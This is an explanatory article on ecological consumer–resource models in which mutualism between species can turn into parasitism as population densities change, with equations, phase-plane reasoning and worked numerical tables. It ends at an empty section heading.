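# Consumer–resource models in which mutualism turns into parasitism as population density changes

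## Mutualism, parasitism and the equations of interacting populations

In mutualism, each of two species does better with the other than without it. For example, bees collect nectar from flowers and carry pollen between them, so the bees eat and the plants set seed. In parasitism, one species gains and the other loses, as when a tapeworm feeds in the gut of a dog. Ecologists describe both interactions with equations for population growth. Since about 2010, they have used one family of these equations, the consumer–resource models, to describe mutualism as an exchange in which organisms consume what their partners supply. In these models, whether the interaction is mutualism or parasitism can depend on the density of the two species, meaning their number or biomass in a given area.

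### From a grid to a continuum

Ecology textbooks usually sort interactions between species into a grid, which Bronstein (1994) describes in *Conditional outcomes in mutualistic interactions*. Each species gets a plus, a zero or a minus for the other's net effect on it. Mutualism is plus/plus, competition is minus/minus, and parasitism and predation are both plus/minus. A net effect is what a species gains minus what it loses, so a large enough change in either can reverse its sign. A flowering milkweed, for example, puts up to 37% of the products of its photosynthesis into nectar, and it benefits overall only as long as pollination is worth more than that.

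Field studies kept finding such movement between mutualism and parasitism. Many plants carry mycorrhizal fungi in their roots. The fungi bring the plant phosphorus from the soil and take carbon compounds in return. Bronstein reports that when researchers add phosphorus to the soil, plants reduce or shed these fungi, presumably because they would be giving up carbon for help they no longer need. The 1997 article *Functioning of mycorrhizal associations along the mutualism-parasitism continuum* suggests that the fungi count as parasites whenever they harm the plant more than they benefit it.

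Some ants eat the sugary waste of treehoppers, which are small sap-feeding insects, and drive off the treehoppers' enemies. In Arizona, in work that Bronstein reviews, Cushman and Whitham kept ants away from some plants and compared them with plants where ants were present. Excluding ants reduced the number of treehoppers per plant by 54–68% in 1985 and 1987. In 1986 the ants made no detectable difference, although they were about as common as before, because the treehoppers' main predator, a jumping spider, was rare that year.

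Soil and spiders are outside conditions, but Bronstein also lists a cause internal to the interaction, the abundance of the partners themselves. The benefit per head often increases as a partner's population grows, then declines when that population becomes large, and feeding partners can take too many resources when there are too many of them. Consumer–resource models are meant to capture this internal cause.

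Findings like these led ecologists to picture mutualism and parasitism as the ends of a continuum. Some specialists in mycorrhizal fungi criticize this view. A review that defends it, *The continuum concept remains a useful framework for studying mycorrhizal functioning*, identifies the trade in resources and the partners' control over the symbiosis as the main factors that determine what each partner gains and loses. Hoeksema and Bruna (2015), in *Context-dependent outcomes of mutualistic interactions*, define context dependence as any change in the size of one species' effect on another, with a change of sign as a special case. A mutualism can therefore weaken a great deal without becoming parasitic.

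Evolution can also move an interaction along the continuum. *From friend to foe and back* (Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff, 2025) gives the example of yucca moths. Some lineages stopped pollinating yucca plants but kept laying eggs in the flowers, where the larvae eat the seeds. The models of changing density instead hold the traits of both species constant and let only their numbers vary.

Whether an infection counts as parasitic also depends on what is measured. Rózsa and Garay (2023), in *Definitions of parasitism, considering its potentially opposing effects at different levels*, imagine hosts that live two years and then leave four offspring, and infected hosts that live one year and leave two. After four years, a single founder of either kind has 16 descendants, because the infected hosts' generations are half as long. The infection is therefore parasitic when measured by an individual's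 lifetime offspring but neutral when measured by the growth of its lineage. Rózsa and Garay also reserve the word parasite for organisms that live in lasting bodily contact with a host. Population models drop that requirement and classify interactions only by the signs of their effects on the growth of whole populations.

### Growth per head and its limits

A population's per-capita growth rate is its rate of growth divided by its size. A rate of 0.3 a year means that a population of 100 is, at that moment, adding 30 individuals a year. The simplest useful equation makes this rate fall as the population fills its habitat:

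per-capita growth rate = r − dN

Here N is the density of the species, r is its per-capita growth rate when it is rare and has no partner, and d is self-limitation, the amount by which each extra unit of density lowers the per-capita growth rate. With r = 0.3 and d = 0.01, growth stops at a density of 30, and the population approaches this density from above or below.

The sign of r distinguishes facultative from obligate mutualists. A facultative species can persist without its partner, so its r is positive, whereas an obligate species cannot, and its r is zero or negative. When r is negative, deaths outnumber births until the partner makes up the difference.

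### Why the first equations failed

The first model of mutualism dates from 1935. According to Hale and Valdovinos (2021), in *Ecological theory of mutualism*, a review of some 90 years of such models, Gause and Witt took the standard equations for two competing species and reversed the sign of the interaction, so that each species raised the other's growth in proportion to its own density. The textbook chapter *Mutualisms* supplies convenient numbers:

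per-capita growth rate of species 1 = r(1 − 0.2N₁ + 0.1N₂)

Species 2 has the same equation with the two species swapped. Alone, each species settles at a density of 5, where 0.2 × 5 = 1. Together they settle at 10 each, where the loss of 2 from crowding cancels the 1 in the brackets plus the gain of 1 from the partner. Mutualism has doubled both populations, which is a reasonable result so far.

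If the benefit coefficient rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the gain from the partner exactly cancels the loss from crowding when the two species are equally dense. The per-capita growth rate then stays at r at any population size, and both populations grow exponentially without limit. With a larger coefficient, the per-capita rate rises as the populations grow. In general, two facultative species reach a stable equilibrium only if the product of their benefit coefficients is smaller than the product of their self-limitation coefficients. Gause and Witt recognised that infinite populations are absurd and thought that the interaction should weaken as populations grow. Theoretical work on mutualism then paused for nearly 40 years.

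The best-known defect of this model is runaway growth, but another matters more here. The coefficient is 0.1 whether the partner has a density of 1 or 1,000,000, so each additional partner helps exactly as much as the one before, and help can never turn into harm. Preventing runaway growth does not by itself fix this. Hale and Valdovinos describe a model in which self-limitation becomes steeper at high density, which keeps the populations finite. The benefit is still proportional to the partner's density, however, so the partner's effect is positive everywhere. The effect can change sign only if it depends on density in some other way.

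### A curve borrowed from predators

Students of predation already had a curve that bends. A predator surrounded by more prey eats more, but only up to a point, since it needs time to handle each animal and eventually has enough. Ecologists call a curve that relates an effect on one species to the density of another a functional response. The common levelling-off version, known as type II, has the formula

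aN / (h + N)

where N is now the density of the species that supplies the food or service. The number a is the saturation level, the ceiling that the curve approaches. The number h is the half-saturation density, at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Take a = 0.6 and h = 0.3. At a density of 0.3 the formula gives 0.3, at 2.7 it gives 0.54, and at 30 it gives 0.594. Going from 0.3 to 2.7 adds 0.24. Going on from 2.7 to 30, a larger step by any measure, adds only 0.054.

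Rosenzweig and MacArthur built this curve into the equations for predators and prey in 1963, and their model is the ancestor of the consumer–resource models of mutualism. The online text *Consumer-Resource Dynamics* gives it in this form:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP/(1 + bN)

dP/dt = c × aNP/(1 + bN) − mP

The left-hand sides are the rates of change of the prey N and the predators P. K is the density the prey would reach alone, c converts eaten prey into new predators, and m is the predators' death rate. The fraction aN/(1 + bN) is the type II curve in another notation, with a ceiling of a/b and a half-saturation density of 1/b. Multiplied by P, this fraction gives the loss to the prey, and c times that loss is the gain to the predators.

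Theorists began to use such curves for the benefits of mutualism in the late 1980s, and the curves stop the runaway growth. Suppose two facultative species, each with r = 0.3 and d = 0.01, gain from each other according to the curve above. Alone, each settles at 30. Together, each settles at about 89.8, and neither can stay above 90, because even the full benefit of 0.6 supports no more than (0.3 + 0.6)/0.01 = 90. How often real benefits level off is less certain. Narayanan, Hale and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Advances in the Ecology and Evolution of Mutualistic Interactions*, note that measured benefits level off at high rates of interaction in some cases and not in others.

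### Reading a phase plane

The equations for two interacting populations are easier to graph than to solve. A phase plane is a graph with the density of species 1 on the horizontal axis and that of species 2 on the vertical axis. Each point is a possible state of the two populations, and the equations give the direction in which that state changes. Each species has a zero-growth line, where its population neither grows nor shrinks. The two populations are at equilibrium where these lines cross.

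Populations return to a stable equilibrium after a small disturbance but move away from an unstable one. Near a saddle point, they move towards the equilibrium from some directions and away from it in others, much as a ball on a mountain pass rolls back towards the middle from the slopes on either side but runs down into one valley or the other.

An invented pair of obligate mutualists shows all of this. Let the per-capita growth rate of species 1 be

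−0.3 + 0.6N₂/(5 + N₂) − 0.01N₁

and let species 2 have the mirror image. Away from the axes, the zero-growth lines cross twice, at densities of 10 and 10 and at densities of 15 and 15. The higher crossing is stable. The lower one is a saddle point. Extinction, at zero and zero, is stable as well, since neither species can grow without the other. If both start at 12, they climb to 15. If both start at 8, they die out.

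A line through the saddle point, called a separatrix, divides the starting densities that lead to coexistence from those that lead to extinction. The region on each side is a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the populations reach the same long-run outcome. A large population of one species does not guarantee coexistence. If species 1 starts at 20 and species 2 at 3, species 2 grows at first, but species 1 declines so quickly for lack of help that both go extinct.

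In this example an additional partner helps at every density, so neither species is parasitic. The pair collapses because the partners provide too little help. Hale and Valdovinos distinguish such thresholds from overexploitation, in which a numerous consumer takes more from its partner than it gives back and drives it towards extinction. Both kinds of collapse can produce a separatrix, so a separatrix alone does not show which kind is occurring. A benefit that levels off does not become harmful, so to model a shift from help to harm the equations also need a term for the losses a species suffers from the interaction.

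### Mutualism as consumption

Holland and DeAngelis (2010), in *A consumer–resource approach to the density-dependent population dynamics of mutualism*, traced the loss in mutualism to the exchange of resources itself. They define a resource as anything that increases the growth of its consumer, at least over some range of supply, and that the consumer typically depletes. Nectar and the sugars a root passes to a fungus both fit this definition. A species gives something up when another consumes what it produces. The growth equation of a species that both supplies and consumes resources therefore has a gain term and a loss term, and each can have its own functional form.

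Earlier models also weighed benefits against costs, but measured them differently from one mutualism to the next. Holland and DeAngelis measure both by the intake and supply of resources, as theories of predation and competition already did. The weak point is the evidence on costs, which Narayanan and colleagues call piecemeal. The population-level estimates they cite are small enough that other influences on births and deaths could outweigh them. A plausible loss term may therefore be negligible in a given field.

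Holland and DeAngelis sort nearly all mutualisms into three classes, according to who consumes what. In bi-directional mutualisms, each species consumes a resource supplied by the other. Corals, for example, live on the products of photosynthesis by algae in their tissues, and the algae take up nitrogen and other nutrients from the coral. Similarly, mycorrhizal fungi supply plants with phosphorus and receive carbon from them.

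In a one-way exchange ("uni-directional" in the paper), only one species supplies a resource, and the other provides a service in return, such as transport or defence. Caterpillars of lycaenid butterflies secrete a liquid that ants drink, and the ants protect them from parasitoids, insects whose young develop in a caterpillar and kill it. The ants may lose foraging time by standing guard, but they supply no resource, so their equation has no term for the loss from supplying one.

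Indirect mutualisms work through a third species. In Müllerian mimicry, two or more species that predators find unpleasant share the same warning pattern, and a predator that has learned to avoid one also avoids the others. The mimics do not consume anything from one another. A model of their populations would also have to include the predator, and Holland and DeAngelis confine their equations to the two classes of mutualism in which the partners interact directly.

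## How benefit and cost curves set the sign of an interaction

Whether a partner's costs come to outweigh its benefits depends on how fast each grows as the partner becomes more numerous. Holland, DeAngelis and Bronstein (2002), in *Population Dynamics and Mutualism*, expressed this as the difference between two curves:

net effect = gross benefit − cost

All three are changes in a species' per-capita rate of reproduction or survival, and all three depend on N, the density of its partner. Earlier studies had made benefits and costs depend on the density of the species that receives them. Holland and colleagues intended their curves for two species that depend entirely on each other. Where several species supply the same service, the value of one more partner also depends on how common the other supplying species are, so a more complicated model is needed.

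The benefit curve has to start at zero because an absent partner provides no benefit, but the cost curve can start above zero. A plant that fills its flowers with nectar once and never refills them bears the same cost however many bees visit, whereas a plant that refills emptied flowers bears a higher cost as visits increase. The partner can also impose the cost directly, as when yucca moth larvae eat the plant's seeds.

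### The main shapes

Suppose the benefit rises linearly with density. If the cost also rises linearly from zero, but less steeply, the net effect is positive at every density and increases without limit, as in the equations of Gause and Witt. If the cost is fixed, the net effect is negative at low densities and positive above a threshold density.

Holland and colleagues suspect that most real net effects level off instead. Once bees have pollinated nearly every flower, another bee adds little benefit. If the cost levels off too, at a lower ceiling than the benefit, the net effect rises to a plateau above zero. It reaches a similar plateau if the cost is negligible up to some partner density and then rises in parallel with the benefit, since the gap between the two curves stops growing. If the cost is fixed and smaller than the benefit's ceiling, the net effect starts below zero, becomes positive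 and then levels off. A partner that helps at one density does not become harmful at a higher one in any of these cases.

The net effect can also rise to a peak and then fall. Holland and colleagues give a formula for this case:

net effect = g₁N/(1 + g₁N) − g₂N/(1 + g₂N), with g₁ larger than g₂

The first fraction is the benefit and the second is the cost. Both approach a ceiling of 1, but the benefit gets there sooner. Because the cost catches up, it is tempting to suppose that it must eventually overtake the benefit. Putting the two fractions over a common denominator shows that it cannot:

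net effect = (g₁ − g₂)N / [(1 + g₁N)(1 + g₂N)]

Every factor on the right is positive whenever N is positive, so the net effect is too. It peaks at N = 1/√(g₁g₂) and then declines towards zero without reaching it. With g₁ = 4 and g₂ = 1, it peaks at a partner density of 0.5, where the benefit is 0.667, the cost is 0.333 and the net effect is 0.333. The net effect falls to 0.119 at a density of 5 and to 0.015 at 50.

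A declining benefit is therefore not yet parasitism, as Holland and colleagues caution. A population can even shrink while its partner benefits it. If the species in this example were obligate and declined at a rate of 0.1 per head without its partner, it would decline at about 0.085 per head with the partner at a density of 50. The population would still be heading for extinction, but more slowly than it would alone.

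Equal ceilings on benefit and cost suit some mutualisms well, such as the one between the senita cactus and its moths, which Holland and colleagues use as their case study. The moths pollinate the flowers, and their larvae then destroy some of the fruit. At worst, the larvae destroy all the fruit that pollination made possible, and the cactus produces no seeds, just as it would without moths.

### What takes the net effect below zero

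For a helpful partner to become harmful at high density, the cost has to end up above the benefit. The most obvious way is for the cost to keep rising after the benefit has levelled off. Take the levelling-off curve from the previous section, with a ceiling of 0.6 and a half-saturation density of 0.3, and subtract a cost of 0.02 for each unit of partner density:

net effect = 0.6N/(0.3 + N) − 0.02N

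The net effect peaks at a density of 2.7, where the benefit is 0.54 and the cost is 0.054. It falls to zero at 29.7, where both are 0.594. Above that density the cost exceeds the benefit, and the net harm can grow without limit because the formula sets no upper bound on the cost.

Plants that house and feed ants seem to have curves of this kind. Holland and colleagues say that protection against leaf-eating insects levels off once the colony reaches a certain size, while the cost of feeding the ants rises in proportion to their number. They conclude that the plant does best with a colony of intermediate size. The curves also imply that a large enough colony would be a net burden, though a real colony might never grow that large. Becks, Gaedke and Klauschies (2025), in *Emergent feedback between symbiosis form and population dynamics*, cite a similar pattern in treehoppers, where the benefit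 of protection levels off at high ant densities while the costs continue to increase.

A cost that levels off can also overtake the benefit if its ceiling is higher. If the cost in the example above were 0.8N/(10 + N), it would start well below the benefit and pass it at a density of 28.8. The curves in the 2002 formula never cross, but only because they have the same ceiling.

The benefit may also shrink. Some ciliates (single-celled organisms) house algae that supply them with sugar. Becks and colleagues expect algae to compete for light and nutrients and photosynthesise less when too many crowd into one host. The host then receives less sugar, while the cost of maintaining the algae stays high or increases.

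Hernandez and Barradas (2003), in *Variation in the outcome of population interactions*, built the crossing of the benefit and cost curves into the growth equations. They objected that even the earlier models with explicit costs and benefits treated each interaction as always beneficial or always detrimental. One of their examples is a crab whose shell is overgrown by sponges or algae. A thicker covering hides the crab better from predators but also damages the shell, and at high coverage the damage may outweigh the camouflage.

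In Hernandez and Barradas's equations, an interaction coefficient gives the effect of each unit of partner density, and it changes from positive to negative as the partner becomes more numerous. They tried four formulas for this coefficient. All four produced a humped zero-growth line, which means that moderate numbers of the partner raise the density at which a species settles and larger numbers lower it again. The line's general shape therefore does not depend on the exact formula. However, a hump alone is weak evidence of parasitism, because Holland and colleagues' one-peaked formula also produces a hump but never becomes negative.

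### A worked example

The simplest of the four coefficients is a straight line, b − cN, which Hernandez (2008), in *Spatiotemporal dynamics in variable population interactions with density-dependent interaction coefficients*, uses for a model of two habitats linked by migration. Multiplying it by the partner's density N gives the effect of all the partners together:

total effect = bN − cN²

The benefit, bN, rises in proportion to the number of partners, N. The cost, cN², rises more slowly than the benefit at first and then faster, since doubling N quadruples it. Becks and colleagues use the same benefit and cost functions in a model whose populations cycle.

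The slope of the curve is b − 2cN, so the curve peaks at N = b/(2c), where one more partner stops helping. The total effect is N(b − cN), which reaches zero at N = b/c, twice the peak density. Between these two densities, each additional partner does harm, but the species is still better off than with no partners.

Hernandez uses b = 1.5 and c = 0.2 for a species that reaches a density of 3 alone. The equation also contains r, which in this model affects how fast the population changes but not the density at which it can settle, so it is convenient to set r to 3 as well. The equation then becomes:

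per-capita growth rate of species 1 = 3 − N₁ + 1.5N₂ − 0.2N₂²

Here N₁ is the density of species 1 and N₂ that of its partner. The peak is at 1.5/0.4 = 3.75 and the zero point at 1.5/0.2 = 7.5. The last column of the table gives the density at which species 1 would settle if N₂ were fixed at the value in the first column.

| Partner density | Benefit | Cost | Total effect | Effect of a slight increase, per unit of density | Species 1 settles at |
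|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | +2.2 | +0.7 | 5.2 |
| 3.75 | 5.6 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 7.2 | +1.8 | −0.9 | 4.8 |
| 7.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 0 | −1.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 13.5 | 16.2 | −2.7 | −2.1 | 0.3 |

Species 1 can survive some harm from its partner. At a partner density of 8, it settles at a density of 2.2, about a quarter below the density it reaches alone. It dies out only if the partner's density stays above about 9.1.

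The factor of two between the peak and the zero point is specific to this formula. In the earlier example, with a benefit that levels off and a cost of 0.02N, the peak was at 2.7 and the zero point at 29.7, eleven times higher. Ecologists therefore need to know the shapes of both curves to predict, from the density at which extra partners stop helping, the density at which parasitism begins.

### Three tests of sign

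In the worked example, the partner becomes harmful at either 3.75 or 7.5, depending on what harm means. Ecologists use at least three tests.

The marginal effect is the change in a species' per-capita growth rate when its partner becomes slightly more numerous. It is the slope of the curve, or a partial derivative if the growth rate depends on several densities. *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism* (Mian, Billiard and colleagues, 2025) classifies interactions by the sign of this effect. It calls a range of densities strictly mutualistic if a slight increase in either species raises the other's growth rate, and parasitic if such an increase lowers the growth rate of at least one of them. It calls a whole model mutualistic if each species benefits from an increase in the other at some combination of densities, even if the two never benefit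 at the same time.

Mian and colleagues classify the interaction in two older models as mutualistic up to a threshold density of the partner and parasitic above it. The first is Zhang's 2003 model. In the second, Neuhauser and Fargione's 2004 model of plants and mycorrhizal fungi, the threshold depends on both species, and a denser plant population can support more fungi before additional fungi do harm.

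The total effect is a species' per-capita growth rate with the partner at its present density, minus its per-capita growth rate with no partner. Holland and colleagues' net effect equals this difference if the cost is zero when the partner is absent. Becks and colleagues also classify interactions by the sign of the net effect, but at one point they illustrate the shift from mutualism to parasitism with a per-capita growth rate that changes from positive to negative. The two criteria are equivalent only for a species that would neither grow nor shrink alone, because a population can grow despite a harmful partner or shrink despite a beneficial one.

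The equilibrium comparison is between a species' long-run density with its partner and its long-run density alone. Hernandez and Barradas define a beneficial interaction this way, and Hernandez keeps the definition in the later model. Holland and DeAngelis likewise call coexistence mutualistic when both species settle at higher densities than they would reach alone. In *Consumer-resource theory predicts dynamic transitions between outcomes of interspecific interactions* (2009), they obtained all six possible pairs of signs, from plus/plus to minus/minus and zero/zero, by changing only their model's parameters.

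Hernandez and Barradas caution that the signs they assign to interactions are not those of the community matrix, a table of how each species' growth rate responds to small changes in density near an equilibrium. Ecologists often take signs from this matrix, which amounts to applying the marginal test at that equilibrium. The equilibrium comparison, in turn, counts any coexistence as a benefit to an obligate species, however much its partner harms it, because the species' long-run density without the partner is zero. Hernandez and Barradas avoid this problem by analyzing only facultative species.

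### How the tests disagree

Two invented populations show the disagreement. Species 1 follows the equation above. For species 2, let

per-capita growth rate of species 2 = K₂ − N₂ + 2N₁ − 0.2N₁²

where K₂ is the density that species 2 reaches alone. The coefficients 2 and 0.2 are again Hernandez's.

With K₂ = 1, the two populations settle at densities of about 4.8 and 6. Alone, they would settle at 3 and 1, so the interaction is mutualistic by the equilibrium comparison. It is also mutualistic by total effect, since at these densities species 2 adds 1.8 to the growth rate of species 1. However, the marginal effect of species 2 on species 1 there is −0.9, so the interaction is parasitic by that test.

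The total effect and the equilibrium comparison can also disagree, but only while the populations are changing. Suppose a good year briefly raises species 2 from 6 to 8. The total effect on species 1 drops to −0.8, so species 1 temporarily does worse than it would without its partner. In the long run, species 1 returns to 4.8 and species 2 to 6, and the equilibrium comparison still gives mutualism.

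An interaction that ends in parasitism can also look like a mutualism at lower densities. In one of Hernandez's cases, species 2 reaches a density of 5 alone, and when the two species interact, species 1 settles at about 1.95 and species 2 at about 8.14. Species 1 would reach 3 alone, so Hernandez classifies it as the victim. But if both species start out rare, species 2 helps species 1 until species 2's density passes 7.5. An ecologist who measured the total effect on species 1 when species 2 was at 4 would find a gain of 2.8 and might reasonably report a mutualism.

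Published models are open to the same ambiguity. In one example from Mian and colleagues, the per-capita growth rate of a species with density x is

13.69 − 0.25(y − 4)² − 0.36x

where y is the density of its partner. Growth is fastest when y is 4, and by the marginal test the partner is parasitic above that density. But with no partner the first two terms come to 9.69, and with y at 6 they come to 12.69. The partner remains a net help until y reaches 8. Mian and colleagues describe a negative slope as harm from the partner's presence, but it is only evidence of harm from a further increase.

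The marginal effect is the right measure for deciding whether to add or remove a few partners. It is a poor measure of parasitism in the ordinary sense, in which the host would be better off without the parasite. The total effect shows whether that is true at present, and the equilibrium comparison shows whether it is true in the long run.

Researchers have made such comparisons in microbes. In *Carbon source diversity shapes bacterial interspecies interactions*, they grew bacteria in pairs and alone on the same carbon sources. After 72 hours, they divided each species' density in the pair by its density alone, and counted the effect as positive if the ratio was significantly above 1 and negative if it was significantly below 1. This resembles the equilibrium comparison, if 72 hours is long enough for the densities to settle. *Metabolic modeling of the International Space Station microbiome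 reveals key microbial interactions* instead compares each microbe's simulated growth rate in a community with its rate alone, which is closer to the total effect. It treats a change of at least 10% as significant.

Comparing outcomes with and without the partner gives only one point on the curve. In the worked example, the total effect is 2.2 at a partner density of 2 and 1.8 at a density of 6. These totals are similar, but adding more partners would help at the lower density and do harm at the higher one. For this reason, Becks and colleagues argue that experiments often need to vary the partner's density, not just remove the partner.

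### Partners that are harmful when rare

The shift can also happen in the opposite direction. Like treehoppers, many aphids feed ants with honeydew, their sugary waste, and gain protection from predators. Holland and colleagues suggest that when ants are rare, supplying honeydew may reduce the aphids' growth and reproduction by more than the protection makes up for. As ants become more common, protection improves and the net effect on the aphids becomes positive.

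A fixed cost produces this pattern. Suppose that ant attendance costs the aphids 0.2, however many ants attend, and that the benefit follows the same levelling-off curve as before, 0.6N/(0.3 + N). The ants are then harmful below a density of 0.15 and helpful above it, with a net effect that approaches 0.4. The marginal effect is positive at every density, because each additional ant adds protection at no extra cost, so the marginal effect alone does not reveal the harm at low density.

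The sign also depends on whether the species bears the fixed cost when no partner is present. A plant that makes nectar every day has a negative net effect on a day without ants, because it bears the cost of the nectar and gets no benefit. The arrival of a few ants leaves it no worse off, because it would have made the nectar anyway. By Holland and colleagues' formula, the net effect of rare ants is negative, but their total effect, measured against a plant with no ants, is positive. Rare ants harm their partner only if their attendance adds a cost, for example if attended aphids produce more honeydew than they otherwise would.

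Mian and colleagues also include a case in which the marginal effect starts out negative and later becomes positive, so the total effect falls before it rises. Reversing the signs in the worked example gives a total effect of −1.5N + 0.2N². Additional partners then begin to help at a density of 3.75, but the species is worse off than it would be alone until partner density reaches 7.5.

### Benefits and costs in different units

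Subtracting a cost from a benefit makes sense only if both are in the same unit. For the senita cactus, Holland and colleagues can express both in fruit, because pollination adds fruit and larvae destroy it. They acknowledge that many mutualisms have benefits and costs in different units. A plant may give its ants sugar and receive protection for its leaves, and an animal may spend time or energy on something that improves its survival. In such cases, the two curves can each be well measured and still not be comparable.

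The sign of the interaction can depend on the conversion between units. In the worked example, a partner density of 6 brings a benefit of 9 and a cost of 7.2, for a net gain of 1.8. Suppose the cost was measured as lost sugar, and each gram lost reduces growth by 50% more than the ecologist assumed. The coefficient c is then 0.3 instead of 0.2, the cost is 10.8, and the net gain of 1.8 becomes a net loss of 1.8. The partner density at which the total effect is zero falls from 7.5 to 5, although the amount of sugar lost at each density has not changed.

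The consumer–resource equations of Holland and DeAngelis measure benefits and costs by the intake and supply of resources, which makes different mutualisms easier to compare. Each equation still needs one coefficient to convert resources consumed into population growth and another to convert resources supplied into lost growth. Applying the equations to a real pair of species requires measuring both.

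Comparing growth with and without the partner avoids the conversion, because growth already combines all the partner's effects. But a single comparison does not separate the benefit from the cost, so it can't be used to predict the effect at other densities. Becks and colleagues propose experiments that measure both curves in units of growth. A researcher would hold one partner at a series of fixed densities and measure how fast the other grows, then repeat the experiment under conditions that make either the benefit or the cost negligible. For ciliates that house algae, dim light would make the benefit negligible, since the algae then make little sugar and most of their remaining effect on the host is a cost.

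## A model of two-way exchange

The formulas in the previous section make a partner harmful at high density because ecologists gave them that shape. In the two-way model of Holland and DeAngelis, the harm follows from consumption, because each species loses some growth by supplying what the other consumes. Both densities can change, so the model also shows whether a partner ever becomes numerous enough to do harm, and what happens to both populations if it does. The equations are:

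per-capita growth rate of species 1 = r₁ + c₁a₁₂N₂/(h₂ + N₂) − q₁b₁N₂/(e₁ + N₁) − d₁N₁

per-capita growth rate of species 2 = r₂ + c₂a₂₁N₁/(h₁ + N₁) − q₂b₂N₁/(e₂ + N₂) − d₂N₂

The paper writes M for density and multiplies each line by the species' own density, which gives the growth of the whole population.

### Gain and loss per head

As before, r₁ is the growth rate of species 1 when it is rare and alone, and d₁ is its self-limitation. The second term is the gain from consuming. Intake follows the levelling-off curve, with a ceiling of a₁₂ and a half-saturation density of h₂, and c₁ converts this intake into growth.

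The third term is the loss from supplying species 2. One member of species 2 takes an amount b₁N₁/(e₁ + N₁) from species 1. This amount rises with N₁ toward a maximum of b₁, and is half of b₁ when N₁ equals e₁. All the members of species 2 together take N₂ times this amount. Dividing by the N₁ suppliers that share the loss gives b₁N₂/(e₁ + N₁) per supplier. The number q₁ converts the lost resource into lost growth.

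As species 2 becomes more numerous, the gain to species 1 levels off, but the loss keeps rising in proportion to N₂. A larger population of species 1 reduces the loss per head, because more suppliers share it. Holland and DeAngelis describe both consumption and supply as saturating, but in the supply term, only the amount that each consumer takes saturates as suppliers become common.

For their main example, Holland and DeAngelis give both species the same illustrative values: r = 0.3, a = 0.6, b = 0.2, c = q = 1, h = e = 0.3 and d = 0.01. The equation for species 1 becomes

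per-capita growth rate of species 1 = 0.3 + 0.6N₂/(0.3 + N₂) − 0.2N₂/(0.3 + N₁) − 0.01N₁

and species 2 has the mirror image. Without the third term, this is the pair of facultative species from the first section, which settled at about 89.8 each.

With these values, when species 1 feeds on species 2, species 1 gains population growth of 0.6N₁N₂/(0.3 + N₂) and species 2 loses 0.2N₁N₂/(0.3 + N₂). The gain is three times the loss, so both species can benefit if each feeds on the other to a similar extent. When both densities are well above 0.3, each member of species 1 gains about 0.6 from feeding and loses about 0.2N₂/N₁ from being fed on. Species 1 therefore loses more than it gains when species 2 outnumbers it by more than about three to one.

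### The two thresholds

The exact threshold for the total effect is the partner density at which gain and loss are equal. Setting the second and third terms equal and dividing both by N₂ gives

c₁a₁₂/(h₂ + N₂) = q₁b₁/(e₁ + N₁)

and solving for N₂ gives

N₂ = (c₁a₁₂/q₁b₁)(e₁ + N₁) − h₂

With the values above, this density is 3(0.3 + N₁) − 0.3, or 3N₁ + 0.6. Above that density, species 1 grows more slowly than it would without a partner.

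The marginal effect changes sign much earlier. The slope of the total effect, as N₂ changes and N₁ stays fixed, is

c₁a₁₂h₂/(h₂ + N₂)² − q₁b₁/(e₁ + N₁)

It reaches zero at

N₂ = √[(c₁a₁₂/q₁b₁) h₂ (e₁ + N₁)] − h₂

which is √[0.9(0.3 + N₁)] − 0.3 in the example. If species 1 has a density of 30, additional partners begin to lower its growth rate when N₂ passes 4.9, but the partners as a group remain helpful until N₂ reaches 90.6. The gap is wide because h₂ is small. A few partners already provide nearly the full benefit, and every further one adds to the loss.

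The table gives the total effect on species 1 at three of its own densities.

| Partner density | Benefit | Total effect if N₁ = 10 | Total effect if N₁ = 30 | Total effect if N₁ = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | +0.44 | +0.45 | +0.46 |
| 5 | 0.57 | +0.47 | +0.53 | +0.55 |
| 30 | 0.59 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +0.51 |
| 70 | 0.60 | −0.76 | +0.14 | +0.40 |
| 120 | 0.60 | −1.73 | −0.19 | +0.26 |

A partner density of 70 is thus very harmful to a sparse population but clearly helpful to a dense one. Because whether partners help or harm depends on the density of both populations, Hale and Valdovinos describe the model's point of collapse as a threshold in the ratio of consumers to suppliers.

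As in the first section, the partner, species 2, cannot stay above a density of 90, even with the full benefit and no loss. At that density, it harms species 1 only if species 1 is below about 29.8, which is almost exactly the density species 1 would reach alone. In this example, therefore, a partner can do lasting harm only to a population that is already smaller than it would be without any partner.

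### Where the populations settle

Without its partner, each species settles at 30, as in the first section. To find a shared equilibrium at which both have the same density N, set N₁ and N₂ equal to N and the growth rate to zero:

0.3 + 0.4N/(0.3 + N) = 0.01N

This rearranges to N² − 69.7N − 9 = 0, whose only positive solution is N = 69.8. Supplying resources therefore lowers each species' density by 20 units compared with the pair that had only benefits, but both are still more than twice as dense as they would be alone.

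There are also two unequal equilibria. Solving the two equations numerically puts them at densities of 25.6 and 83.2, with either species in the larger role. Both are saddle points. Including the empty habitat, the model has six equilibria:

| Species 1 | Species 2 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unstable |
| 30 | 0 | stable |
| 0 | 30 | stable |
| 69.8 | 69.8 | stable |
| 25.6 | 83.2 | saddle point |
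| 83.2 | 25.6 | saddle point |

At the shared equilibrium of 69.8, the partner adds 0.597 to a species' growth rate and subtracts 0.199, for a total effect of +0.398. The marginal effect is −0.0028, so one more unit of partner density slightly lowers the growth rate. Mian and colleagues would therefore place this equilibrium in a parasitic region, although both species are more than twice as dense as they would be alone. If species 2 were held at 60, species 1 would rise from 69.8 to 73.4. Species 1 would reach its highest density, about 86, if species 2 were held near 8.5. Without species 2, it would fall to 30.

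At the saddle point where its density is 25.6, species 1 is below the 30 it would reach alone. This counts as parasitism when equilibrium densities are compared, but it cannot last, because a small disturbance sends the populations towards either mutualism or the loss of species 1. Hale and Valdovinos find that parasitism ends in collapse in most versions of this model. In the models of Zhang and Hernandez, however, a victim and its exploiter can also coexist stably.

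Mian and colleagues prove that, whatever the exact numbers, a saddle point must lie between a stable state with both species and a stable state with only one if both states are on the same zero-growth line. The proof assumes that each species has a single continuous zero-growth line, that its growth changes sign across the line, and that the two species' lines cross wherever they meet.

### Rare suppliers and numerous consumers

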